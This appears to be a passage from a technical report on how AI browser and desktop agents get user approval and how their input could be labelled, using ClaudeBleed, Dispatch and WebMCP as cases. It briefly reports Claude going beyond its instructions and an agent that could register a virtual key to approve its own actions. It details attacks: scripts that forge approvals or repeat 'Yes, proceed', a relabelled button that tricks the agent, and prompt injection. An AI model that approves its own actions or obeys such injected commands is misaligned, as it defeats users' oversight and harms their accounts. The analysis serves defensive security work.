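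Training a model to ignore instructions in web pages would probably not stop this attack, because the forged instruction arrives through the same channel as the user's own. Lee and colleagues identify the failure to check where prompts come from as one of two root causes, and recommend that the background process verify each prompt's origin. An agent needs to check who sent an instruction, just as High Sierra needed to check who sent a click to its dialogs. A single forged instruction can produce hundreds of clicks that every later check accepts.

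Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend, among other things, that browsers reserve certain sensitive actions for real users, for example through a secure interface. They do not expect more warnings to help, because earlier studies found that people overlook warnings and tire of prompts. Chrome could block its own agent from a reserved action fairly easily, because it can detect when that agent has control.

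Desktop agents are harder to exclude. Chrome would have to find out whether a click came from a mouse, which it could do on Windows but not on Wayland.

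## Who clicks "Approve" when an agent asks, 2025 to 2026

Agents still ask the user to approve some steps, such as paying for an order or sending a message. An *approval click* authorises the agent to start or continue an action. It has to come from a person, unlike the agent's own clicks, which are all synthetic.

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a train ticket. The agent fills in the journey with dozens of synthetic clicks and key presses, then asks, "Buy this ticket for £64?" If the agent could also click "Approve", a prompt injection that made it change the ticket could also make it approve the purchase. Other software must not be able to answer for the user either, but in 2026 Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, allowed this.

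### ClaudeBleed

Claude for Chrome accepts some messages from Anthropic's website, claude.ai. The security company LayerX found that the extension checked whether a message came from that website, but not which script there had sent it. Any other browser extension, even one with no special permissions, could therefore run a script on the site and give Claude instructions in the user's name. The flaw became known as ClaudeBleed.

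In LayerX's tests, Claude shared a Google Drive file with an outsider and copied source code from a private repository. In another test it summarised the user's last five emails, sent the summary to an outside address and deleted the sent message.

Claude asked for confirmation before sensitive steps, but it accepted the answer through the same channel as the instruction. LayerX's script kept replying "Yes, proceed" until Claude went ahead, even when Claude asked for a more specific answer. LayerX concluded that Claude did not firmly tie an approval to a particular action. When Claude still refused to share a file, the researchers relabeled the "Share" button as "Request feedback" and told Claude to click that. A person asked to approve the same click on the altered page could have made the same mistake.

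LayerX reported the flaw on April 27, 2026. Anthropic replied the next day that it already knew about the problem and that the next version would remove the code that received these messages. Version 1.0.70, released on May 6, kept that code but added approval prompts in the extension's side panel, where other extensions can't click. But the prompts did not appear in a mode called "Act without asking", and LayerX found a way to open a second panel that behaved like this mode, even for users who had kept the default, "Ask before acting".

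### Nine tasks and a forged click

In May Anthropic also stopped outside callers from writing their own instructions and limited them to nine tasks whose wording was fixed inside the extension. The Hacker News lists them: three practice prompts for new users, three tasks on DoorDash, Salesforce and Zillow, and three that read the user's Gmail, calendar, and latest Google document with its comments.

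When a user clicked a particular button on claude.ai, the extension read a task's name from the button and opened the side panel with that task loaded. Manifold Security, another security company, found that the extension didn't check isTrusted, which is false for a click that script dispatches. Another extension could therefore create a matching button, dispatch a click on it and start any of the nine tasks. Manifold demonstrated this with six lines of script.

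Manifold gave the flaw two scores on CVSS, a standard scale for the severity of security flaws that runs from 0 to 10:

| Mode | What happens after the forged click | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before acting (the default) | The task loads, and the user has to approve it before Claude reads anything | 7.7, high |
| Act without asking | The task runs without a prompt | 9.6, critical |

A score of 7.7 is plausible even though the user can stop the attack by refusing. The request appears in Claude's own panel and describes a task that Anthropic wrote, so a user could easily approve it without wondering who had started it.

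The fixed wording limits what an attacker gains. Claude reads the mail in its side panel, which the malicious extension can't see. To get the contents out, the attacker would probably also need a prompt injection, for example in an email that Claude reads during the task.

Manifold also reported that the extension's side panel started with all permission checks switched off if its address contained a certain parameter. A red warning appeared only after the session had begun. Only the extension itself could build such an address, so an attacker would first have needed another flaw.

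Manifold sent Anthropic both reports on May 21, and Anthropic acknowledged them the next day. It later closed the one about the forged click because the earlier ClaudeBleed report already covered the underlying problem and "remains open pending a complete fix". It also closed the other, as informative, saying the extension sets the parameter only for tasks the user has chosen to run unattended.

The explanation for the forged click would have been reasonable if the complete fix had followed. Anthropic marked its internal report on the problem as resolved before June 9, but on July 7 Manifold found the same code in version 1.0.80, eight releases after the version it had reported. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) quotes Manifold's complaint that "the bypass is still six lines of JavaScript". The Hacker News unpacked version 1.0.80 and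 confirmed both findings. By July 14 Anthropic had neither released a patch nor responded publicly.

In August Anthropic released the extension for general use as Claude in Chrome. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes new defences against prompt injection but doesn't mention the forged click. It is unclear whether a later version added the missing check.

### Would an isTrusted check be enough?

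Manifold proposed adding one line of code to make the extension ignore any click whose isTrusted value is false. This would stop the attack Manifold had demonstrated. The check would also be more reliable in the extension than on an ordinary web page, because Chrome isolates an extension's scripts from other scripts.

Even with the check, there would be other ways to start a task. The results below follow from how browsers set isTrusted, not from tests on the extension.

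| How someone starts the task | Would the check stop it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A script dispatches a click or calls click() | Yes | isTrusted is false |
| An extension uses Chrome's debugger interface | No | The browser dispatches a trusted click |
| A program injects a click into the operating system | No | The browser treats it like a click from a mouse |
| The user clicks a disguised button | No | The click is real |
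| A script sends the extension a message | No | There is no click to check |

The debugger interface adds little to the danger, because an extension with permission to use it can already, without using Claude, read pages where the user is signed in. A program that can inject input is a more serious threat, because it could also click the approval button in the side panel.

The disguised button is the most awkward case. The extension trusts a button on the page to name the task, and any other extension that can change the page can create such a button. It could label the button "Close" and wait for the user to click it. The fake tutorial in *Cloak and Dagger* worked much the same way on Android. The check would make no difference to direct messages if the extension still accepts a task name that way.

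A more secure design would put the button that starts a task in the side panel, where a web page cannot draw or click it. LayerX recommended that the extension verify who sends it messages and tie each approval to one action with a single-use token. These measures would have prevented LayerX's repeated "Yes, proceed" from approving any action.

### An approval button on a web page

Dispatch is an Anthropic feature for sending tasks from a phone to an agent on a computer. The agent runs in the Claude Desktop app, where it can change files and run commands. *ThisBash Escape* (2026), Weizman's report for the company Forever Security, shows that Dispatch also accepted instructions from an ordinary signed-in session on claude.ai. The agent's approval buttons appeared there as part of the web page, so a browser extension that controlled the page could both give an instruction and approve it.

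In Weizman's test, a script prompted Claude to install an unfamiliar software package. When Claude hesitated, the script sent reassuring messages in the user's name. It also clicked any "Allow" button that appeared. The package then opened the Calculator app, which showed that an attacker could have run other programs with Claude's permissions. Forever Security knew of no real attacks.

An isTrusted check on the "Allow" button would have been weak protection, as it is on any page where a malicious script runs. The script might also be able to send the approval to Anthropic's server without clicking anything. Weizman argues that a signed-in web session alone is not evidence that the user authorised a command.

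Anthropic accepted the report as valid in May 2026 but closed it as a duplicate of a problem it had already found. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026), Anthropic told the researchers in October that it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of that month. In early November, existing users could still "keep using it for now", according to the help page.

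Other companies' agents have had similar problems. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) reports that a single Forever Security extension could control Claude in Chrome and the agents in Comet, Edge and Opera Neon. Each of these agents accepts commands from one trusted web page, and the extension inserted its own code into that page. The extension needed two permissions, one of which ad blockers commonly use.

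### What stronger approval channels prove

A product can ask for approval somewhere harder to reach than a web page. The channels below differ in what an answer proves.

| Channel | What an answer shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A button on a web page | Something with access to the page gave it | A script, another extension or the agent may have clicked |
| A dialog drawn by the browser | It did not come from the page | A program may have injected the click into the operating system |
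| Windows' secure desktop | No ordinary program on the computer gave it | A USB gadget may have typed it |
| A security key that needs a touch | Someone touched a key registered to the account | Who touched it, and what they thought they were approving |
| A fingerprint or face | A registered person was there, if the device accepts no PIN instead | What they thought they were approving |
| A phone with its own display | Someone using the phone approved the details it showed | Whether another route can submit the same answer |

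An agent that clicks from inside the browser cannot click a browser dialog, but a desktop agent can. Desktop agents cannot reach the Windows secure desktop, but Windows uses it for requests such as administrator rights. The prompt identifies the program requesting those rights and has no field for purchase details such as the price of a train ticket.

Security keys take a different approach, since the proof comes from a separate device. Websites use them through WebAuthn, a W3C standard for signing in without a password. It can also confirm a single action:

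1. The website sends the browser a random value called a challenge.
2. The browser combines the challenge with the website's address and passes a hash of them to the key.
3. The key waits for a touch.
4. The key signs the hash together with a byte of flags, using a private key that never leaves the device.
5. The website checks the signature against the public key it stored when the user registered the device.

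Bit 0 of the flags records user presence, which normally means a touch. Bit 2 records user verification, which means the device also checked a fingerprint, a face or a PIN. A touch alone gives 00000001, and a touch with a fingerprint gives 00000101. These flags are a mark, like the injected flag on Windows, but malware on the computer can't change them without invalidating the signature.

The signature doesn't show that the person understood the request. Suppose a prompt injection makes the agent order a ticket for £640, and the website asks for the key. The user expects to pay £64, sees the key's light blink and touches it. The website receives valid proof that someone was present, but the user didn't intend that purchase.

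The remedy is to show the details where the agent can't alter them and to include them in what the key signs. Secure Payment Confirmation, another W3C specification, does this for payments. The browser displays the payee and the amount in its own dialog, and the signature covers both. This is close to the trusted path that Langweg and Kristiansen wanted for online banking. Malware that controlled the browser could still show a false amount, which is a reason to display the amount on a phone.

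Software can also imitate a security key. Chrome's debugger interface can create a virtual key for testing that answers every request as if someone had touched it. The virtual key doesn't hold the private key of the user's real device, so a website where the user has registered the real device will reject the virtual key's signature. But if the website lets anyone in a signed-in session register a new key, an agent could register a virtual one and approve its own actions from then on. The website should therefore require the existing key before it accepts a new one.

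Some passkeys (WebAuthn login keys) are stored in software such as a password manager. The test for "user presence" may then be a click in a dialog, and that click could be synthetic.

A second device helps only if the approval has to come from that device. Dispatch did not meet this condition, because a web page could send the same answers that people sent from their phones. Text message codes have a similar weakness when the user's messages also appear on the computer where the agent works.

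These channels also require different physical abilities. Someone who types by eye control may be unable to touch a key but able to use face recognition. A product that accepts only one kind of approval could lock out the users who depend most on an agent.

### Handing over passwords and payments

Agent products hand some steps to the user instead of asking for approval. OpenAI's Operator, a 2025 agent that worked in a remote browser, had the user take over to enter passwords and card details. OpenAI said it took no screenshots of what the user entered during that time. Chrome's agent may likewise leave a payment to the user.

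A handover keeps the password from the agent but does less to protect the account, because once the user has signed in, the website treats the agent's clicks as the user's. Often there is no handover, because the user signed in earlier. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* points out that this agent is signed in wherever the user is, and that no setting prevents this. Borah (2026), in *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model*, argues more broadly that vendors can fix bugs, but no patch removes the authority an agent has while it works.

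A payment handover protects the user more, since they can check the total and decide whether to pay. But the agent has already filled the basket and may have entered the delivery address, so the user needs to check those too.

The model usually decides when to hand control to the user, and a prompt injection may stop it from doing so. A bank that requires confirmation in its own phone app doesn't depend on that decision. The agent can fill in the whole payment form, but the bank won't release the money until someone confirms the payment in the app.

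### People approve almost everything

Even an approval that definitely came from a person may mean little if the person didn't read the request. The best figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which traditionally asked before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%.

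A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most of the commands were probably safe. Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before it started work, though they may have rejected many of those for reasons other than safety.

In a more direct experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to use Claude Code in a test environment. Once per session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

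People may be more careful with their own files than the testers were, since the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was replacing these prompts with an automatic check. But approving out of habit would explain the decline during a session. Bolton described the same habit with Wayland's prompts.

Many users had already reduced the number of prompts they saw. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

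A security key would not break this habit, because someone who had to touch it 50 times a day would probably stop reading the requests too. Strong approval channels are more useful when they are reserved for a few serious decisions and show the details clearly.

### A classifier approves instead

Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which an AI classifier reviews actions before they run. In the experiment, it blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89.0%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only 6 of the 116 it allowed, so 110 got past both. Adding their review to the classifier's would therefore have raised the share of blocked commands only to 89.6%.

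The classifier did somewhat worse in an earlier test, missing 17% (about nine) of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. For example, when a user asked Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change, the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the change's history. LayerX had exploited a similar confusion, in which a general "Yes, proceed" counted as approval for a specific action.

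On August 14, 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. Claude in Chrome also approves actions automatically unless the user switches this off. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most other Claude apps.

This weakens the protection against a forged click. In July, the default mode still showed the user an approval box before Claude read any mail. The classifier instead checks whether Claude's actions match the user's request. If a forged click can still start the Gmail task, the classifier would probably treat the task as the user's request, and reading the mail would match it. The same applies to any attack that sends instructions in the user's name. The classifier may still stop the most harmful results, since Claude Code's version has rules against sending secrets to outsiders, whatever the user seems to have asked for.

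Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Such changes are rare, so touching a security key to approve each one would be little trouble, and users have a reason to read what they are approving because the stakes are high.

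## Proposals to label agent input as its own kind, 2025 to 2026

isTrusted sorts clicks into two groups, and those from Chrome's agent almost certainly fall into the same one as clicks from a mouse. A mail site that wanted to be stricter when an agent presses "Send" would need a third group, so that it could tell person, agent and script apart.

Participants raised this idea at a November 2025 W3C session, recorded in *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model* (2025). John Wilander remarked that the web used to have a "user agent", the standards term for a browser, and now had a third agent, and he suggested that agents might need their own interface. Victor Huang wanted to keep the AI agent separate from the browser so that the browser could enforce fixed rules on the agent, whose behaviour is hard to predict.

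The three groups can overlap, because an agent may fill in a form that a person then checks and submits. WebMCP, a proposal that Google and Microsoft are developing, has a label for this case.

### How WebMCP labels a form

WebMCP lets a web page offer its functions to AI agents as tools. Without it, according to InfoQ (2026), an agent has to study the page's code and screenshots, work out which button does what, and calculate the coordinates for a simulated click. Google calls this actuation, meaning that the agent clicks and types "as though it were the human user engaging with your website" (quoted in PPC Land).

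A developer can create a tool either by registering a JavaScript function or by adding a few attributes to an ordinary form. The label belongs to the form version. Klepper and Beaufort (2026), in *Declarative API*, Google's guide to it, use the example of a customer support form. If a user asks an agent to find a missing package, the form works like this:

1. The developer has given the form a toolname and a tooldescription. The browser turns its fields into a structured list for the agent, including the choices in the menu that decides which team gets the request.
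2. The agent calls the tool with the values it wants to enter.
3. The browser moves the focus to the form and fills it in. The user can see the values, and by default Chrome draws a dashed outline around the form.
4. The user clicks "Submit". If the developer has added the attribute toolautosubmit, the form is submitted without this click.
5. The page's script receives a submit event whose agentInvoked property is true.

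Chrome enforces the wait in step 4 for its own agent. Chromium's *Connect declarative form tools to ActorTask::Pause* describes a change that pauses the agent's task until the user clicks the "Submit" button. Chrome rejects actions from a paused agent, so the agent shouldn't be able to fill in the form through the tool and then click "Submit" itself.

### What agentInvoked covers

In *Early Feedback from the Angular Team*, Doug Parker (2026) tested the form version for Angular, a framework for building web applications. Parker expected agentInvoked to be true only when the agent submitted the form, but found it true when the form was waiting for a person to submit it. François Beaufort of Google explained that the property shows whether the browser's agent filled in the form. Parker suggested agentPopulated or agentParticipated as clearer names. Beaufort liked both, but Google's guide still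 used agentInvoked in September 2026.

The entries marked "inferred" below follow from this explanation, not from a test.

| What happens | agentInvoked |
|---|---|
| The agent fills in the form through the tool, and the person clicks "Submit" | true |
| The agent fills in the form through the tool, and the form submits automatically | true |
| The agent types into the fields and clicks "Submit" as a person would | Probably false (inferred) |
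| The agent calls a JavaScript tool that sends the data itself | No submit event to check (inferred) |
| A person fills in and submits the form | false (inferred) |

A site can tell the first two cases apart because its developer chose whether to allow automatic submission. The property doesn't show which fields the agent filled in, whether the person corrected them, or which company's agent it was.

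The third case is the important gap because an agent that clicks the ordinary page never calls the tool, so the browser has no tool call to report. Google's guide says the property is true whenever an AI agent triggers a form, which could be read to include such clicks. Chrome could include clicks by its own agent, because it records when that agent has control, but not clicks by a desktop agent.

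The property also exists only inside the browser. The website's server doesn't receive its value unless the page's script sends it with the form, and anyone who controls the browser can change what the script sends.

### A trial, not yet a standard

*WebMCP*, by the W3C's Web Machine Learning Community Group, is a draft that is not on the W3C's standards track. Chromium's *Intent to Experiment* (2026) approved a public trial in Chrome versions 149 to 156 and estimated general release in version 157. A site in this kind of trial can turn the feature on for its visitors without asking them to change any settings. Microsoft's *WebMCP* page gave November 17, 2026 as the end of a similar trial in Edge.

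Companies began adopting WebMCP without waiting for a standard. In August, Southern (2026) reported in *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites* that OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare were putting it into live products. Nabors (2026) writes in *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents* that ChatGPT's built-in browser supports it.

Most of this activity doesn't involve agentInvoked, which belongs to the form version of the tools. In August, Dominic Farolino of Google reported that developers in Chrome's trial had registered JavaScript tools about 172 million times and form tools about 20,000 times. A page may register its tools again at every visit, so a few large shops could account for much of the difference, but developers still hardly use form tools. The label may also change, because *WebMCP*, an unofficial guide, notes that the specification defines only the JavaScript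 version so far.

JavaScript tools arguably need a label less, because a mouse click on the page doesn't call them. A site can log each call as a request made through the interface for agents, but that doesn't show that an AI model made the request or that a person wanted it.

### The Technical Architecture Group's review

Farolino gave the registration figures to the Technical Architecture Group (TAG), which reviews proposed web features for the W3C. W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026) contains the discussion, which began in June. The TAG published its current thinking on October 26 and stressed that this was not a decision.

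The members disagreed about whether agents should have a separate interface to web pages. Marcos Cáceres, who also contributed to WebKit's critical position, feared that it would split the web. Cáceres and some others wanted developers to describe their pages better in HTML instead, which would help both agents and screen readers. Christian Liebel liked the proposal and found it a natural interface for developers. Farolino asked the critics for evidence that better HTML would be enough, since AI companies had independently settled on tools.

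If an agent uses tools, the browser can label each tool call, but if the agent uses the same buttons as everyone else, the browser has to label individual clicks, which is harder and sometimes impossible.

Matthew Atkinson, another TAG member, asked whether the specification should distinguish an agent that helps someone in a browser from one that runs with no person present. Farolino replied that WebMCP can't verify whether a human is controlling the browser. A program could control it through the DevTools Protocol, and the browser would then call the tools in the usual way. A label for agents would therefore not show whether a person is present.

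They also disagreed about security. Farolino argued that agents can already carry private data from one site to another using ordinary forms, so the problem has to be solved outside WebMCP. Atkinson accepted that the problem predated WebMCP, but thought that building agents into the web platform before solving it would make it worse. Sarah Drasner answered that agents were already reading pages and encountering prompt injections, and that WebMCP would improve on this. The TAG now plans a separate document on agents in browsers, covering security, privacy and the delegation of a user's identity.

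### Is an agent a user agent?

Four days before that comment, the TAG published a note, W3C's *User Agents* (2026), which defines a user agent as software that interacts with websites on behalf of its user. The definition includes AI systems that "perform automated actions on the user's behalf". The first draft, W3C's *Web User Agents* (2025), mentioned AI systems that summarise pages or help people use them, but not automated actions.

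This definition treats the AI agent, like the browser, as working for the user, whereas Huang wanted the browser to supervise the agent. The two views can be combined, since one part of a program can supervise another while both work for the user. But they suggest different answers to whether a website is entitled to know about the agent.

According to the note, a user agent owes its user protection, honesty and loyalty. Honesty means telling the user what the software did, but doesn't include a duty to tell the website. Protection includes revealing only necessary data to sites, in line with the user's preferences. The note doesn't discuss labels for agents, but a browser maker could cite this passage as a reason not to send one by default.

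The note also allows a user agent to help its user make a "credible commitment", which is a restriction that a site requires before it provides a service. For example, a ticket seller might accept agents only from browsers that guarantee a person presses "Buy". The user would give up some automation and some privacy in return for being allowed to use an agent there. This example is not from the note, which discusses copy protection for films. Neither the W3C nor its members have endorsed the note, so it is only advice.

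### Signed requests

A site can also identify an agent by the web requests it sends. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, proposed a method called Web Bot Auth in 2025. It builds on a general internet standard for signing web requests:

1. The company that runs the agent creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one on its own website.
2. The agent's software adds a signature to each request, with a time limit and the address where the site can find the public key.
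3. The site checks the signature. If it is valid, the request came from someone who holds that company's private key.

The IETF, which develops the internet's technical standards, set up a working group on the method in 2025. OpenAI adopted it that year for ChatGPT agent, which worked in a remote browser.

A signature is much harder to forge than the browser name in every request, which any program can copy. However, it identifies a company and doesn't show whether a person or an agent made a particular click. If the user takes over the remote browser to type a password, the resulting request presumably has the same signature as the agent's requests. The navigator.webdriver property has the same limit because it describes the whole browser.

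Signing suits agents that run on a company's own servers, where the company can protect its private key. It is harder to use for agents that run on the user's computer. If every copy of the program contained the same key, anyone could extract it and sign requests in the company's name. Giving each computer its own key would avoid this, but sites could then recognise the user across visits unless the designers prevented it.

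### Separate accounts for agents

Operating systems already keep two people's actions apart by giving them separate accounts. Microsoft applied this approach to agents in November 2025 with agent workspace, an experimental feature it released to people who test early versions of Windows 11. The feature was off by default, and only an administrator could switch it on.

In an agent workspace, the agent has its own account and desktop session, and the user can keep working in theirs. Because the accounts are separate, the system can record which one changed a file. Windows limits the agent's access to the user's files, but the user can give it access to folders such as Documents and Downloads.

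Running the agent in a separate session avoids much of the trouble with marking input events. SendInput inserts events into the session where the calling program runs, so an agent confined to its workspace can't click on prompts in the user's session. Windows can also attribute everything that happens in the agent's session to the agent, unless the user steps in, so it doesn't have to examine each click.

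The agent's separate Windows account protects the computer better than it protects the user's online accounts. A shop's website receives no information about the Windows account, and if the user has signed in to the shop in the workspace, the agent can spend the user's money just as it could on the main desktop.

### What a label would be good for

The most modest use of a label is record-keeping. At present, if a customer disputed the £640 train ticket from the earlier example, the railway's records would probably show a signed-in customer and a normal purchase. With a label, they could show that an agent had filled in the form and that the site had required a person to submit it. The customer needs a record too. In its note, the TAG asks user agents for "meaningful visibility" into what they did when the user couldn't easily observe it.

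Sites could also limit what agents do. The railway might let agents search for trains and fill in passengers' names, but leave toolautosubmit off the payment form. It might also ask for an extra confirmation whenever agentInvoked is true. Alan Buxey pointed out at the W3C session that an agent can click "yes" itself, so the request would have to go through an approval channel that the agent can't reach.

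Liability is less straightforward. A label can help establish whether an agent was involved, and a signature can show whose agent it was, but neither determines who should pay when a prompt injection in a stranger's review leads to a purchase. The user, the agent's maker and the site that published the review could still blame one another. They would at least have some agreed facts to argue from, which they may not have now.

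### Objections and replies

A site that can recognise agents can exclude them or charge them more. At the W3C session, a participant who signed as AramZS asked why a site wouldn't set different prices for agents, and added that publishers were "well incentivized to give users with agents in their browser a bad experience". In 2025, Cloudflare began testing a service that lets sites charge automated crawlers, which identify themselves with signed requests. The group behind WebMCP has discussed a list of permitted agents, according to minutes from March (W3C, 2026).

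One reply is that shops want agents as customers. Yoav Weiss, who is deploying WebMCP on Shopify's storefronts, told the TAG that the storefronts already offer tools for searching the catalogue and managing orders. Another participant in the session, dveditz, thought that a well-known company would face a public relations disaster if customers discovered it charged agents more, though many small shops might try it. These replies are persuasive for large shops but weak for publishers that depend on advertising, since an agent can read an article without anyone seeing the advertisements. A technical label can't forbid sites from charging agents different prices, though a law or contract could.

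The draft specification names assistive technologies among the software that may call a page's tools. If a screen reader called one and the browser set agentInvoked, the site might learn something about the user's disability or, if it doesn't accept agents, refuse the form. Thomas Steiner raised a related problem in 2025. An agent that helps a disabled user may have to ignore a site's warning that some data is sensitive, because the user needs help with that data.

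Browsers could leave the label off for assistive technology, much as Android treats declared accessibility tools differently from other services. Someone would then have to decide which programs qualify, and an AI agent that books trains for a blind user is hard to classify. Labeling a single action, such as one form, instead of everything the person does on the site would reveal less about them. It would also let a site that objects to agents at one step still serve the user at the others. Atkinson also sees a benefit for disabled people in WebMCP itself, because many never discover the features of a site that could help them, and an agent might find those features.

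Voluntary labels can't stop dishonest software, such as a ticket tout's program, because it can click the ordinary page, use another browser or send unsigned requests. Sites would then have to fall back on behavioural detection, which misjudges some people. The best argument for labels is that honest agents have a practical reason to use the labelled route. Idan Levin, whose company published a benchmark of WebMCP, reported that agents working from the structure of the page used 5 to 10 times as many tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, and took 4 to 5 times as long as agents using WebMCP. Levin's company has an interest in the result, but a large difference is plausible, since one tool call replaces a series of looking and clicking. The incentive lasts only as long as sites treat labelled agents well, because a shop that blocks every agent that identifies itself gives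 other agents a reason not to.

A manipulated agent differs from a dishonest one. When a prompt injection takes over Chrome's agent, the attacker influences the model, but the browser still sets the label. In the vacuum cleaner example, a mail site that offered its "Send" form as a tool without automatic submission could make the agent wait for the user's click, regardless of the hidden instructions. The attacker could get around this by instructing the agent to ignore the tool and click the ordinary "Send" button, since that click probably has no label. To prevent this, Chrome would have to label every click its agent makes.
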